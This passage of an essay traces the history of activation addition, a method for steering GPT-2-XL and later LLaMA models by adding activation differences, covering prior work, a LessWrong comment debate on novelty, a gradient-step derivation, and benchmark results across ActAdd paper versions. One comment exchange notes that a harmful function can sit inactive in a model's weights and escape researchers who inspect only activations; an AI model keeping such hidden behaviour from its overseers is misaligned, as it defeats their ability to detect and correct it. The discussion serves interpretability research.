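Subramani and colleagues tested whether a vector, with its 768 adjustable numbers, might simply store the sentence for the model to decompress. They tried to recover sentences with their words shuffled and random strings of tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the vectors rely at least partly on what the model has learned about language. They also ran eight searches per sentence from different random starts. The vectors lay close together, and their average still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4. The May group read this as evidence that GPT-2 represents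 features linearly.

Their experiment on sentiment comes nearest to activation addition. They found steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. To reverse the sentiment of a new sentence, they found its own steering vector and added the offset:

*z*(new) = *z*(sentence) + λ · (average *z* of target sentiment − average *z* of original sentiment)

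The number λ plays the same role as an injection coefficient. At λ = 1, the method left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, and at 1.5 it produced "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative worked less smoothly. "The taste is excellent!" became a string of repetitions about bitter taste at 1.5, then "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Overall, the method did about as well as several autoencoders, including one built for this task, but systems based on machine translation techniques did clearly better. Ten positive and ten negative examples were enough for competitive results. Subramani and colleagues called the method unsupervised, although someone had to label those examples.

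Once the sentence vectors exist, computing this offset takes only averaging and subtraction, but finding those vectors took a separate gradient descent for each of the 200 example sentences and for every sentence the researchers wanted to change. They used the offset to rewrite complete sentences, whereas the May group added its vectors while the model processed a prompt and let it continue the text. They also added the same vector at the first position or at all positions, while an activation addition usually has a different vector for each position it covers.

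The May group's main step beyond this paper was to replace a vector found by gradient descent with one computed from the model's own activations. They argued that this also reveals more about GPT-2. Gradient descent can search all possible vectors for one that produces the wanted output, so its success need not mean that the model organises its activations in any simple way. The difference between the activations from two runs is not optimised in this way, so if adding it works, the model must already have some linear organisation. The argument is sound up to a point, but the group chose its prompts, layers and coefficients by trial, so its vectors were also partly selected for the output they produced.

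Two other studies from early 2023 used vectors learned from data. Hernandez and colleagues used optimisation to learn how to encode a fact as a vector, then changed individual facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by adding such a vector at one position. Neel Nanda edited the activations of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. He used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from the activations, to find directions for whether a square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. By moving the activations along such a direction, he could make the model predict moves as though a piece had changed colour, although flipping two pieces at once worked less reliably.

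### Differences between weights

Ilharco and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to a model's weights in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which they made public in December 2022. If θ₀ stands for the weights before finetuning and θ₁ for the weights afterwards, the task vector is their difference, and the edited model has the weights

θ₀ + λ · (θ₁ − θ₀)

With λ = 1, the result is the finetuned model. A negative λ moves the model away from the finetuned behavior. For example, one can make a model less toxic by finetuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting its task vector from the original model. One can also combine task vectors for different tasks in one model.

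The formula for a task vector looks just like the one for a steering vector, and the May group called the two methods "dual" to each other. A task vector requires a complete finetuning run, but it can capture whatever a set of examples can teach, even if nobody can think of two prompts that differ in the right way. Task vectors do not contradict the group's claim of novelty, because they consist of weights and come from optimisation. The post at first compared the two methods only in a footnote, and the group added a paragraph after a reader complained.

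Merullo and colleagues (2023), whom the May group cited for "parallel work", studied how a language model names capital cities. Partway through the network, the model's best guess for Poland's capital is "Poland". The MLP in layer 19 then adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". The researchers took this vector from an ordinary run of the model and added it in an unrelated context, where it turned "China" into "Beijing". Their result would refute the group's claim if it had come first. But their paper appeared after the post, later in May 2023, so the group must have added the reference afterwards.

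The fourth version of *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, contains a table that sorts steering methods by what they modify and how they obtain the vector. The table below sorts a wider range of work by the same two criteria and by the kind of model.

| Work | What changes | How one finds the vector | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
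| Mikolov and colleagues | Nothing in a running model | Difference between two word vectors | Word embeddings |
| *It's not Greek to mBERT* | A word's representation | Difference between two language vectors | Masked language model |
| Larsen and colleagues; White | Latent vector | Difference between averages; in White's analogies, between two images | Image generators |
| Goh | Latent vector | Automatic decomposition | Image and text models |
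| Dathathri and colleagues | Stored keys and values | Gradients during generation | GPT-2 |
| Subramani and colleagues | Activations | Gradient descent for each sentence | GPT-2 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Weights | Difference before and after finetuning | Image and language models |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Activations at one position | Learned encoding of facts | GPT-J |
| Nanda | Activations | Trained linear probes | Othello-GPT |
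| Merullo and colleagues | Activations | Output of one layer in another run | Language model |
| The May 2023 post | Activations at several positions | Difference between two prompts | GPT-2-XL |

### Earlier edits without optimisation

The post's appendix on related work leaves out two lines of research that come closer to refuting the claim than most of the work it includes.

Three years earlier, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff at Apple had edited GPT-2's activations without gradients. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), they looked for individual neurons that detect a concept, such as birds. They collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contained the concept and a similar range that did not, ran the model on both sets, and ranked its 414,720 candidate neurons by how well each one's output separated them. To steer the model, they held the best neurons at the median value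 they had shown when the concept was present. With 60 neurons held, the model continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows, and with 200 it mostly repeated the word "bird".

*Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2022, used the mean in place of the median. The researchers took 1,037 prompts about people in various occupations and increased the number of fixed neurons until the model was as likely to continue with "she" as with "he". The median number needed was 15. At that point the text had lower perplexity than text from two rival methods, one of them a version of Plug and Play Language Models.

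This method steers without optimisation, but it replaces neuron values rather than adding to them. Fixing a neuron at *m* when its current value is *h* in effect adds *m* − *h*, which changes with every input. The neurons are also inside the layers rather than in the residual stream. The May group's claim therefore still holds as worded, though it would have been false if they had left out the word "adding" and claimed the first activation edit of a language model without optimisation.

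Suau and colleagues had also claimed priority, writing in their 2020 paper that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody before them had conditioned a ready-made language model without retraining or extra parameters. In their later paper, they acknowledged that the word-list version of Plug and Play Language Models could also do this.

The second omission is more serious. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) treats the output of an MLP as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

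MLP output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + *m*₃*v*₃ + …

The vectors *v* are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients *m* depend on the input. Comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers spent less than five minutes searching GPT-2's vectors by hand for ones that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the coefficients of ten such vectors at 3, which is high for this model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Banning a list of words reduced it to 46.9 per cent, and a method that lowers the probability of undesired words reduced it to 37.2. However, fixing the coefficients also raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, a larger increase than with either the word-probability method or a less effective automatic choice of vectors.

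Raising the coefficient on *v* from *m* to 3 adds (3 − *m*) · *v* to the residual stream. If *m* is normally close to zero, this is almost the same as adding 3 · *v* every time, so *v* is effectively a steering vector. Nobody used gradient descent to find *v*, and adding it changed what GPT-2 wrote.

The ten vectors, however, are weights, not activations recorded from a prompt. If "activation vectors" means only recorded activations, the experiment doesn't contradict the claim. But the May group can hardly insist on that meaning, because when they conceded that others had already steered models with "activation vectors", they were referring to work like that of Subramani and colleagues, who found their vectors by gradient descent. Under the broader meaning, there is a good case that the toxicity experiment came first. The group could reply that the amount added varies with *m*, so it is not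 quite a fixed vector, but this is a weak defence.

Researchers who study how models work had also been copying activations from one run into another for some years, a technique called activation patching. It can change the output without optimisation, but it replaces activations instead of adding to them. They usually use it to find out which parts of the network matter for a given answer.

No one in these earlier cases subtracted a generative language model's activations on one prompt from those on another and added the difference to a third run. The group's claim of novelty is easiest to defend when limited to this method. A single overlooked paper could still disprove it, and the literature on controlling generated text is large.

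### "A brand new way to interact with language models"

The group made broader claims elsewhere in the post. In the opening summary they described adding activation vectors to forward passes as "a new scalable way of interacting with language models", and in the conclusion they called their "simply generated activation additions" a "brand new way to interact with language models". The second claim is defensible if "simply generated" means "without optimisation". The first has no such qualification, and it conflicts with the group's own concession, because Subramani and colleagues had added vectors to GPT-2's forward passes a year earlier.

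Even older work counts against any broader claim that steering through activations was itself new. Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single neuron in an LSTM, an older type of text network, tracked the sentiment of product reviews, and that fixing its value made the network write favourable or hostile ones. They found the neuron with a trained classifier, so their result does not contradict the narrow claim, but it is a clear case of controlling generated text by changing an activation. Researchers had also been switching off attention heads since at least 2019, which the May group's definition includes, so the group coined a name for an existing practice.

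The broad phrase fits better as a description of what the user has to do. Suau and colleagues needed at least a hundred sentences with a concept and a hundred without it. Dathathri and colleagues needed a scoring model or a word list, and in the toxicity experiment someone had to search through the model's weights. With activation addition, a user needs little more than two short phrases. As far as the earlier work shows, that was new for language models, although anyone with an image model and three photographs could already do much the same using White's analogies.

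## The argument over related work in the post's comments

Readers discussed the post's novelty in the comments. Their longest exchange was about the related-work appendix and its discussion of task vectors, the differences in weights that Ilharco and colleagues had used. Turner revised the appendix during the exchange, so some objections refer to text that no longer exists.

### Thomas Kwa's praise

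Thomas Kwa called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and wrote that it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by around 1 per cent. Another reader asked what he ranked below it and suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT, had arguably done more for alignment.

Kwa answered that the field needs ways to control how AI systems behave while learning how they work inside. RLHF leaves a model's workings opaque, whereas an activation edit acts on internal states that researchers can study. He also valued the post for making some questions concrete, such as whether a complex prompt can be broken into vectors from simpler ones. But he did not mean that the post was the largest advance in performance, and he doubted that adding a "be nice" vector would make a very powerful system safe.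 On 25 May he added that he now found RLHF more impressive for what it gets systems to do, but he still thought that activation editing had opened up more promising directions, and he kept the post in his all-time top ten.

One of Kwa's reasons concerned task vectors, which are directions in weight space. He considered directions in activation space more valuable, because the consequences of a future system's thinking might be far removed from its weights. A commenter replied that weights can be more useful when a model has acquired a harmful function that stays inactive during the runs a researcher examines, because the function is in the weights but may not show up in the activations. This commenter wanted both kinds of method. Kwa thought cases of inactive harmful functions were uncommon. He was "very impressed" by the task vector paper too, but still leaned towards activations, with fairly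 high uncertainty.

Turner also called the task vector work exciting. If activation additions turned out to change only a model's style, he expected them to matter less than task vectors.

### The request and the formatting break

The thread on related work began with a comment from Dan H, who is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. His LessWrong profile URL contains his full name, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile links to his personal website. He asked whether "these sorts of posts" could have more thorough related-work sections and noted that empirical papers usually mention ten or more works. He had been looking for the task vector paper and found a sentence about it in a footnote only after many minutes.

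Turner thanked him and explained he had moved some of the related work into footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, was less receptive. He counted about ten works in the section and its footnotes, so the section already met what he called a "pretty arbitrarily established bar". He saw nothing wrong with citing a paper in a footnote, and thought the comments were a good place for readers to add anything missing. He also said he did not know the literature well enough to judge whether the post had left out something crucial.

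Hendrycks replied that a good related-work section becomes essential as the number of papers grows. He said he had seen many papers in the past year that steered models with arithmetic on internal vectors, and that readers unfamiliar with them would think the post especially novel. He did not accept a citation elsewhere in the text as a substitute for a comparison in the related-work section.

A reader whom Hendrycks called Daniel then noticed that the two sides had read different amounts of the appendix. Hendrycks had mistaken a visual break partway through for the end of the section. The text after the break covered Mikolov, Larsen, White, Radford, Upchurch and several others. Hendrycks acknowledged the mistake and later said he had thought the section covered only two works. He added that the works after the break were much older, and that task vectors still got only a footnote.

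Once the misreading was cleared up, Habryka and Hendrycks still disagreed about how deeply a paper should discuss related work. Habryka pointed to one of Hendrycks's own recent papers, where the related-work section was mostly a list with perhaps half a sentence on each item. He argued that a critic who thinks a particular comparison is missing or wrong should name it, which is different from asking for more thoroughness in general. Hendrycks answered that the depth of a comparison should depend on how close the earlier work is. Many of his papers had no closely related predecessors, he said, because he preferred to work in areas before they became popular. In a paper that did have two, he and his co-authors had discussed them for two paragraphs and compared their method with them in about half of the paper. He thought that when one method edits activations and another edits weights, readers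 need a fuller conceptual comparison or, preferably, experiments.

Hendrycks has the stronger argument about depth, because the footnote described what task vectors are but did not help a reader decide which method to use. Habryka was right that Hendrycks had not asked for this in the opening comment, and Hendrycks conceded that it would have been better to name the task vector paper from the start.

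### Efficiency and performance

Another commenter gave the best argument for treating the two methods as different. Making a task vector requires finetuning, which takes many backward passes (the computations that work out how each weight should change) over a lot of data. Activation addition takes one forward pass on a tiny amount of text, or two for a contrast pair. The commenter said it therefore uses orders of magnitude less data and computing.

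Hendrycks accepted this and asked whether the faster method performs worse. Its speed is not evidence of how well it steers. A method that takes seconds is useful for trying out ideas even if it steers less well, but it is not a replacement for finetuning until someone has compared the results. The commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for instance on reducing toxic text, and wanted to see one too. They also pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, before the task vector paper appeared. Hendrycks replied that papers take months to write and that researchers usually go by the date on arXiv.

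Elsewhere in the comments, a reader wondered whether subtracting a "violence" vector could outdo an earlier project at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, which had tried to train a model not to describe injuries. Someone replied by citing a page of the task vector paper where Ilharco and colleagues compare subtracting a task vector with finetuning as ways to reduce toxic text. One of the May group objected that task vectors were weight vectors and probably not very similar to activation additions. The mechanisms do differ, but researchers could still compare the methods by giving both edited models the same prompts and measuring how often each writes something toxic and how much its perplexity rises.

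A member of the group also mentioned an advantage of task vectors that the post had left out. If training can make a model less honest, subtracting the resulting task vector might make it more honest, even where training for honesty directly would fail. In a later comment on an introduction to representation engineering, Dan H wrote that many of the best-performing methods for controlling a model's representations modify its weights. He gave no figures there and was not referring to activation addition in particular.

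### Comments as peer review

One participant questioned whether a forum post should meet the standard of a published paper. They compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a manuscript to a journal, with commenters acting as referees, so an omission in a post is no more scandalous than one in a submitted manuscript. They thought that LessWrong still lacked a good way to mark finished work, and that the posts that survive its annual review come closest. Another commenter later called it "kind of silly" to hold forum posts to the standard of a journal submission.

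The comments worked partly like a journal's peer review. Readers found faults in the appendix, and Turner fixed several of them within the same discussion, much faster than a journal would have. But a forum post is public before it is revised, whereas a journal article is normally revised before publication. Kwa's opinion of the post, for example, was already public while people were still arguing over what it should have cited. A forum also has no editor who can make an author answer a referee.

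In a comment outside the main thread, a reader recommended the 2022 paper on promoting concepts in the vocabulary space and said that its researchers had chosen directions by hand, without gradient descent. That toxicity experiment comes closest to refuting the group's claim to be first, but the appendix still leaves it out.

Other readers contributed references of their own:

- One recommended a 2016 paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings, an early use of vector arithmetic.
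- One had co-written a 2022 conference paper that built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary, to tell the model what type of answer to give.
- One came from the research group behind a paper on "concept algebra" in text-to-image models. That paper states conditions under which arithmetic on concepts should work, and the reader conjectured that some of the post's failed vectors violate similar conditions.

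### "Well-explored ideas"

The most developed criticism came from jsteinhardt, an account that later posted the Transluce founders' letter introducing their AI research lab. In a short first comment, jsteinhardt wrote that the post was hard to engage with because they could not tell whether it was basically the same as the task vector paper, that they assumed it was, and that the new paragraph on task vectors had not helped. They also worried that experts had stopped raising such points on LessWrong because of responses like the one Hendrycks was getting, which they described as nitpicking by a moderator.

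Turner replied that the two works were very different and asked what the important point was. He did not consider Habryka's correction a nitpick, because it had improved Hendrycks's understanding of the post. jsteinhardt had earlier criticized LessWrong posts because their sections on prior work were often unclear or missing, and Turner said he had written the section with that criticism in mind.

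The second comment, which took jsteinhardt about an hour to write, was much more specific. They called the post more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and thought that Hendrycks had concentrated too much on one paper. They considered the closest comparison to be research on activation vectors in image models, which Hendrycks had missed because of the formatting break. They also listed controllable text generation, activation patching, and edits along probe directions. They accepted that the group had cited work in each of these areas, except perhaps controllable generation, so missing references were no longer the main complaint.

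They objected that all of this work varies one idea, controlling a model by modifying its activations or weights. Researchers can learn a direction or find it by averaging, apply it to activations or weights, and use an image model or a language model. The objectors thought none of these choices made a large conceptual difference, so the group had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about. They therefore thought that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers, and they took Kwa's comment as a sign that it had.

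The group's best defence is that its vectors are quicker to make and that GPT-2-XL, unlike an image decoder, was never trained for such additions. These points support the narrow claim about finding vectors without optimisation, but they don't resolve jsteinhardt's complaint about the broader wording.

Algebra partly supports the claim that weights and activations are interchangeable. Adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at every position has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that the preceding MLP adds to its output and that belongs to the model's weights. In *ActAdd*, the forum announcement of the later paper, the group describes the method as "adding a bias to the forward pass". In the May post, however, the additions cover only a few positions and usually differ from one position to the next, so no fixed bias can reproduce them.

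### Whether averaging is a step of gradient descent

jsteinhardt argued that learning and averaging are similar because averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". This is exactly true for a simple classifier.

Suppose a researcher has *n* activations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from one layer. Half come from texts with some property and have the label *y* = +1, and half come from texts without it and have the label *y* = −1. A linear classifier gives each activation the score *w* · *x* and should give positive scores to the first half and negative scores to the second. The logistic loss measures how badly it does:

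*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ *w* · *x*ᵢ))

With σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), the gradient of this loss is

∇*L*(*w*) = −(1/*n*) Σ σ(−*y*ᵢ *w* · *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

If the classifier starts at *w* = 0, every score is zero. Since σ(0) = ½, every example then has the same influence on the gradient. Write μ₊ for the average activation with the property and μ₋ for the average without it. The activations in the two halves add up to (*n*/2)μ₊ and (*n*/2)μ₋, so

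∇*L*(0) = −(1/2*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ = −¼(μ₊ − μ₋)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient. After one step of size η, the classifier is

*w*₁ = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This points exactly along the mean-difference vector. With a single pair of prompts, the averages are the two activations *a* and *b*, so the step is (η/4)(*a* − *b*). That is the activation addition at one position, with an injection coefficient of η/4. A coefficient of +5 corresponds to a step size η of 20.

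The result needs balanced classes. If a fraction *p* of the examples have the property, the first step is

*w*₁ = (η/2)(*p*μ₊ − (1 − *p*)μ₋)

When *p* is not ½, this usually includes some of the component that all activations share, which contrast pairs are meant to cancel. The match also generally ends after the first step. After that, examples the classifier already gets right have less influence than the others, and the direction drifts away from the mean difference. Researchers normally train probes for many steps, so a finished probe can point in a noticeably different direction from a mean-difference vector.

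Optimising a steering vector through the whole model is another problem altogether. The classifier looks for a direction that separates two sets of activations. Subramani and colleagues looked for a vector that makes GPT-2 write a particular text. Take the simplest case, in which the text is a single token and the vector *v* starts at zero. The loss is −log *p*(token | prompt, *v*), and the first step is

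*v*₁ = η *D*ᵀ(*t* − *q*)

Here *q* lists the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and *t* has a 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. The matrix *D* records how a small change in *v* changes the scores from which the model computes those probabilities. *D* depends on all the layers after the injection, while the difference *a* − *b* depends only on the layers before it and involves no target text.

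The two vectors can therefore differ. If GPT-2-XL encoded a property at layer 6 but no later layer used it, the difference *a* − *b* would still include the property, but *v*₁ would have no component in that direction, and adding *a* − *b* would not steer the model. Conversely, a contrast pair always gives a difference of zero at the starting marker, yet Subramani and colleagues recovered whole sentences almost perfectly by optimising a vector for the first position alone.

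The argument therefore weakens any sharp distinction between averaging and training linear probes, such as those Nanda used on Othello-GPT, but not the distinction the group had drawn near the top of the post between its own vectors and those that others had optimised through a language model. The finding that *a* − *b* steers GPT-2-XL at all is an experimental result that does not follow from the algebra of the classifier.

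### What changed in the post

Turner removed the ambiguous break, moved references from the footnotes into the main text of the appendix, and added subheadings. By his count, the appendix cited 14 papers. He also added the paragraph on task vectors, in which he explained that they require finetuning and referred readers to a list of advantages that activation additions have over finetuning. When he quoted this paragraph later in the thread, "has" had become "may have". He drafted a longer version for jsteinhardt, in which he stated that activation addition does not change the weights. This clarified how the mechanisms differ, but his critics had asked why the difference mattered.

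He thanked jsteinhardt for the long comment and expected it to improve both the post and the paper the group was preparing. The phrase jsteinhardt objected to is still a heading in the post, and the opening summary still makes much the same claim.

The group did not add the experiments that the critics wanted, so the post still has no comparison with task vectors and no data comparing averaged directions with learned ones. In a footnote, the group wrote that they had not yet tried averaging several steering vectors, or optimising them to interfere less with the rest of the model.

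## From the post to the ActAdd paper, version by version

The group was already preparing a paper when Turner answered jsteinhardt, and it eventually included some of the comparisons the critics had asked for. The first version appeared on arXiv on 20 August 2023, three months after the post. Gavin Leech designed new experiments and figures, wrote the method as a formal algorithm, drafted the main text from the post and extended the literature review. On his website, he puts his contribution at 190 hours.

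The group gave the method its present name, activation addition (ActAdd), in their forum announcement, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*. They reported "surprisingly broad control" over the output and no damage to performance on unrelated tokens. Over the following year or so, they changed the main experiments, the title and finally the claim.

| | First preprint | Fifth version | ICLR 2025 text |
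|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 August 2023 | 10 October 2024 | Undated, apparently later than the fifth version |
| Title | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Same as the fifth version |
| Authors | Turner, Thiergart, Udell, Leech, Mini, MacDiarmid | The same six and Vazquez | The same seven |
| Models | GPT-2-XL, with timing tests on other GPT and OPT models | LLaMA-3 and OPT, among others | LLaMA-3.1-8B, with GPT-2-XL for tests of prediction |
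| Benchmarks | OpenWebText, ConceptNet | Detoxification and sentiment tests | RealToxicityPrompts, /pol/, IMDb reviews, OpenWebText, ConceptNet |
| Headline claim | Control of topic, sentiment and style, with factual performance preserved | State of the art in detoxification and in turning negative text positive | Substantial control, but below the state of the art |

"State of the art" means the best result reported on a given test. LLaMA and OPT are families of models from Meta. The group kept the original title through the fourth version. Across the versions, they also tested Llama-1-13B and GPT-J-6B.

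### Larger tests of the wedding vector

For the paper, the group replaced the post's few dozen sentences written by GPT-4 with OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. According to the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents, half of them containing at least one wedding-related word, and split them into sentences. Adding the wedding vector at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1 lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on wedding-related sentences. This result is considerably stronger than the one on GPT-4's sentences because OpenWebText is close to GPT-2's training data.

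The ActAdd paper also extended the post's analysis from a single next-word prediction to a large part of the vocabulary. It compared the model's predictions with and without the vector for about 500,000 tokens from 500 documents, 29,000 of them distinct. For each token that occurred more than 20 times, it averaged the change in log probability. For most tokens, the changes roughly followed a bell curve, but large increases outweighed large decreases, and the tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings.

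The post had never stated how often steering succeeds. In the paper, more than 90 per cent of completions were about weddings when the vector was added at layer 6, the best layer, against about 2 per cent without steering. The vector already had an effect at the first layer. The group had favoured layers 10 to 17 in the post, but there they also wanted predictions about other subjects to stay unchanged. The paper's test counted only whether the model talked about weddings, so a vector that makes it predict weddings everywhere scores very well.

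Other topics gave smaller effects. The group generated 1,000 completions for each of several one-token vectors, with a coefficient of 2, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each completion was about the intended topic. Relevance rose on every topic, by 5 to 25 per cent. The scoring and settings differ from those of the wedding test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the wedding vector had been the group's running example since the spring and was probably a favourable case.

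### Side effects and running time

To test whether steering damaged the model's knowledge, the group used ConceptNet, a set of everyday facts that other researchers had turned into a benchmark of 29,774 sentences. Each sentence has one expected answer, and the score, P@K, is the probability that this answer is among the model's *K* most likely tokens. Steering barely changed the score on facts unrelated to the steering vector. That is useful evidence about stored facts, but the later benchmarks showed that a model can recall a single word correctly and still write worse paragraphs.

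The first preprint also contained a test of speed. The group timed 100 forward passes on batches of random tokens, then repeated the procedure with an activation addition at layer 6, using ten random seeds for each model. They defined the extra cost as

premium = (mean time with ActAdd ÷ mean time without) − 1

The slowdown from ActAdd stayed roughly flat as models grew in the OPT family, and it fell in the GPT family. The largest model tested had 2.7 billion parameters, so the group's claims about much larger models were extrapolations. They are reasonable, because ActAdd adds only a small, simple computation. But the phrase "scales naturally with model size", which appears in the abstract and the announcement, refers only to running time. The timing test provides no evidence about whether steering works as well in a large model as in a small one.

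In an appendix, the group added an argument to the post's experiment on whether a steering vector is a hidden extra word. Their example adds three times the activations for "wedding" at the position of the word "I" and subtracts three times the activations for a space. No sequence of tokens corresponds to this, so activation additions include inputs that prompts can't produce. The argument doesn't show whether the model does anything with these inputs that a good prompt couldn't also achieve, a question that became much more prominent in the later versions.

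### A different case for the method

In the first preprint, the group still relied on shard theory to conjecture that steering might control properties that finetuning cannot reach. In the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues begin instead with what they call an "elicitation overhang", meaning abilities that a model has but that nobody knows how to bring out. They point out that telling a model to think step by step can greatly raise its test scores without giving it any new information about the problem, so the model must already have had the ability.

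Their main example is a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may have the internal machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but because it imitates its training data accurately, it gives eloquent mathematical prose a low probability. There may therefore be no prompt that produces such prose, but editing activations to strengthen both kinds of processing at once might still produce it.

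The idea is coherent, but none of the group's experiments tests it. The group measured topic, toxicity and sentiment, all of which an ordinary prompt can influence. Reasoning would have been a better test, but the group explained in the first preprint that GPT-2 was too weak for it. LLaMA-3.1-8B is far more capable, yet in the ICLR text the group still lists the effect on reasoning as unexamined.

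### Toxicity and sentiment against rival methods

The benchmarks are the most important addition, because with them the group finally compared activation addition with other ways of steering. For toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, many of which provoke abusive continuations. They also used posts from /pol/, a political board on the site 4chan that is notorious for abuse. On both sets, they steered with "love" minus "hate" at layer 6, with a coefficient of 3. They scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API and measured its disfluency by the perplexity that LLaMA-3.1-8B assigned to it.

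The rivals all act on the model's choice of the next token:

- FUDGE uses a trained classifier to favour tokens that are likely to lead to the wanted kind of text.
- SelfDebias lowers the probability of tokens that become likelier when the model is told to expect toxic text.
- PreADD runs the model with and without an extra instruction and scales the difference between the two sets of predictions.
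- Language model arithmetic (LMA), by Dekoninck and colleagues, combines the predictions of several models and can include a classifier.

The figures in the ICLR text are as follows, and lower is better throughout:

| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
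| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
| LMA | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |
| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| PreADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition reduced toxicity by 20 per cent, which placed it third among the six methods and close to the second. The best method, LMA with a classifier, reduced it by 29 per cent. On /pol/, activation addition came last, reducing toxicity by 6 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the best method. It also raised disfluency to about two and a half times the normal level.

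Bias in the model that judged the text may have raised the method's disfluency score a little, but it can't account for a score of 48. The judge was nearly the same as the model that wrote the text, so anything that pushes the writing model away from its usual output will tend to count as disfluent. (The group named the steered model as LLaMA-3-8B beside the table and as LLaMA-3.1-8B in the text.) But apart from SelfDebias, whose gain was small, the rival methods moved the output further from its usual toxicity on /pol/ and hardly affected disfluency.

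The group also can't attribute the whole gap to its rivals' extra training, because PreADD needs none. Like activation addition, PreADD takes a difference between two runs, but it does so at the end of the network. It outperformed activation addition slightly on the first set and clearly on the second, with much less damage to fluency. Activation addition still takes less compute, because PreADD has to run the model an extra time for every token.

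The settings may also have been poor. Turner and colleagues chose them by a simple grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. The benchmark used a coefficient of 3 and layer 6, the lowest values in both ranges. When the best setting is at the edge of a search, the usual next step is to search beyond it. A coefficient below 3 might have damaged the text less, although it might also have reduced toxicity less.

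The group tested sentiment steering on 1,000 IMDb film reviews, trying to make the model continue each one with the opposite sentiment. They used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment had changed.

| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20.7% | 17.2 | 20.0% | 18.5 |
| Prompting | 26.5% | 17.9 | 24.6% | 18.4 |
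| ActAdd | 39.5% | 29.2 | 34.9% | 29.3 |
| PreADD | 42.0% | 19.3 | 33.9% | 19.1 |
| LMA with classifier | 47.1% | 17.0 | 45.9% | 17.5 |

Here the group finally compared its method with a prompt, and activation addition changed the sentiment considerably more often. The prompted text was much more fluent, however, so a user who cares about quality might not choose the steered version. The fifth version claimed the state of the art in turning negative text positive, but in this comparison activation addition came third of seven methods on that task, 11 percentage points behind the best.

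### Why the group withdrew its claim

In the abstract of the fifth version, the group claimed state-of-the-art results on both tasks and wrote that steering preserved performance on other tasks. In the ICLR abstract, Turner and colleagues state that activation addition "does not achieve SOTA" and that it "sometimes" preserves performance. They say they made the change because other researchers had since released stronger methods, activation addition did not consistently outperform its rivals in the group's later standardised tests on /pol/, and it substantially increased perplexity.

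The first of these reasons applies better to the earliest versions than to the fifth. Dekoninck and colleagues had made LMA public in November 2023, more than ten months before the group uploaded the fifth version, so the claim was already doubtful by October 2024. After that, the main change was that the group tested more rivals on more data. The group has also not fully retreated. In the ICLR text's closing discussion, they still suggest that activation engineering can redirect a model "without damaging general performance", which is hard to reconcile with the disfluency on /pol/. Their conclusion, where they report good results on topics and mixed ones on toxicity and sentiment, is more accurate.

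The referees may have prompted this correction, but Leech's page doesn't establish what they objected to or whether ICLR accepted the paper. He classes the work as a preprint and links to its record on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes submissions, reviews and decisions. His page itself contains neither the reviews nor the decision.

The group uploaded the fifth version, with its claim intact, on 10 October 2024, nine days after ICLR's deadline for full papers. In the ICLR text, the group describes that claim as an initial impression, so the text is probably a revision from after the deadline. ICLR lets authors revise their submissions while they discuss them with referees. The referees may have asked for the wider tests, but the group could equally have decided to run them itself.

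### How the claim to be first changed

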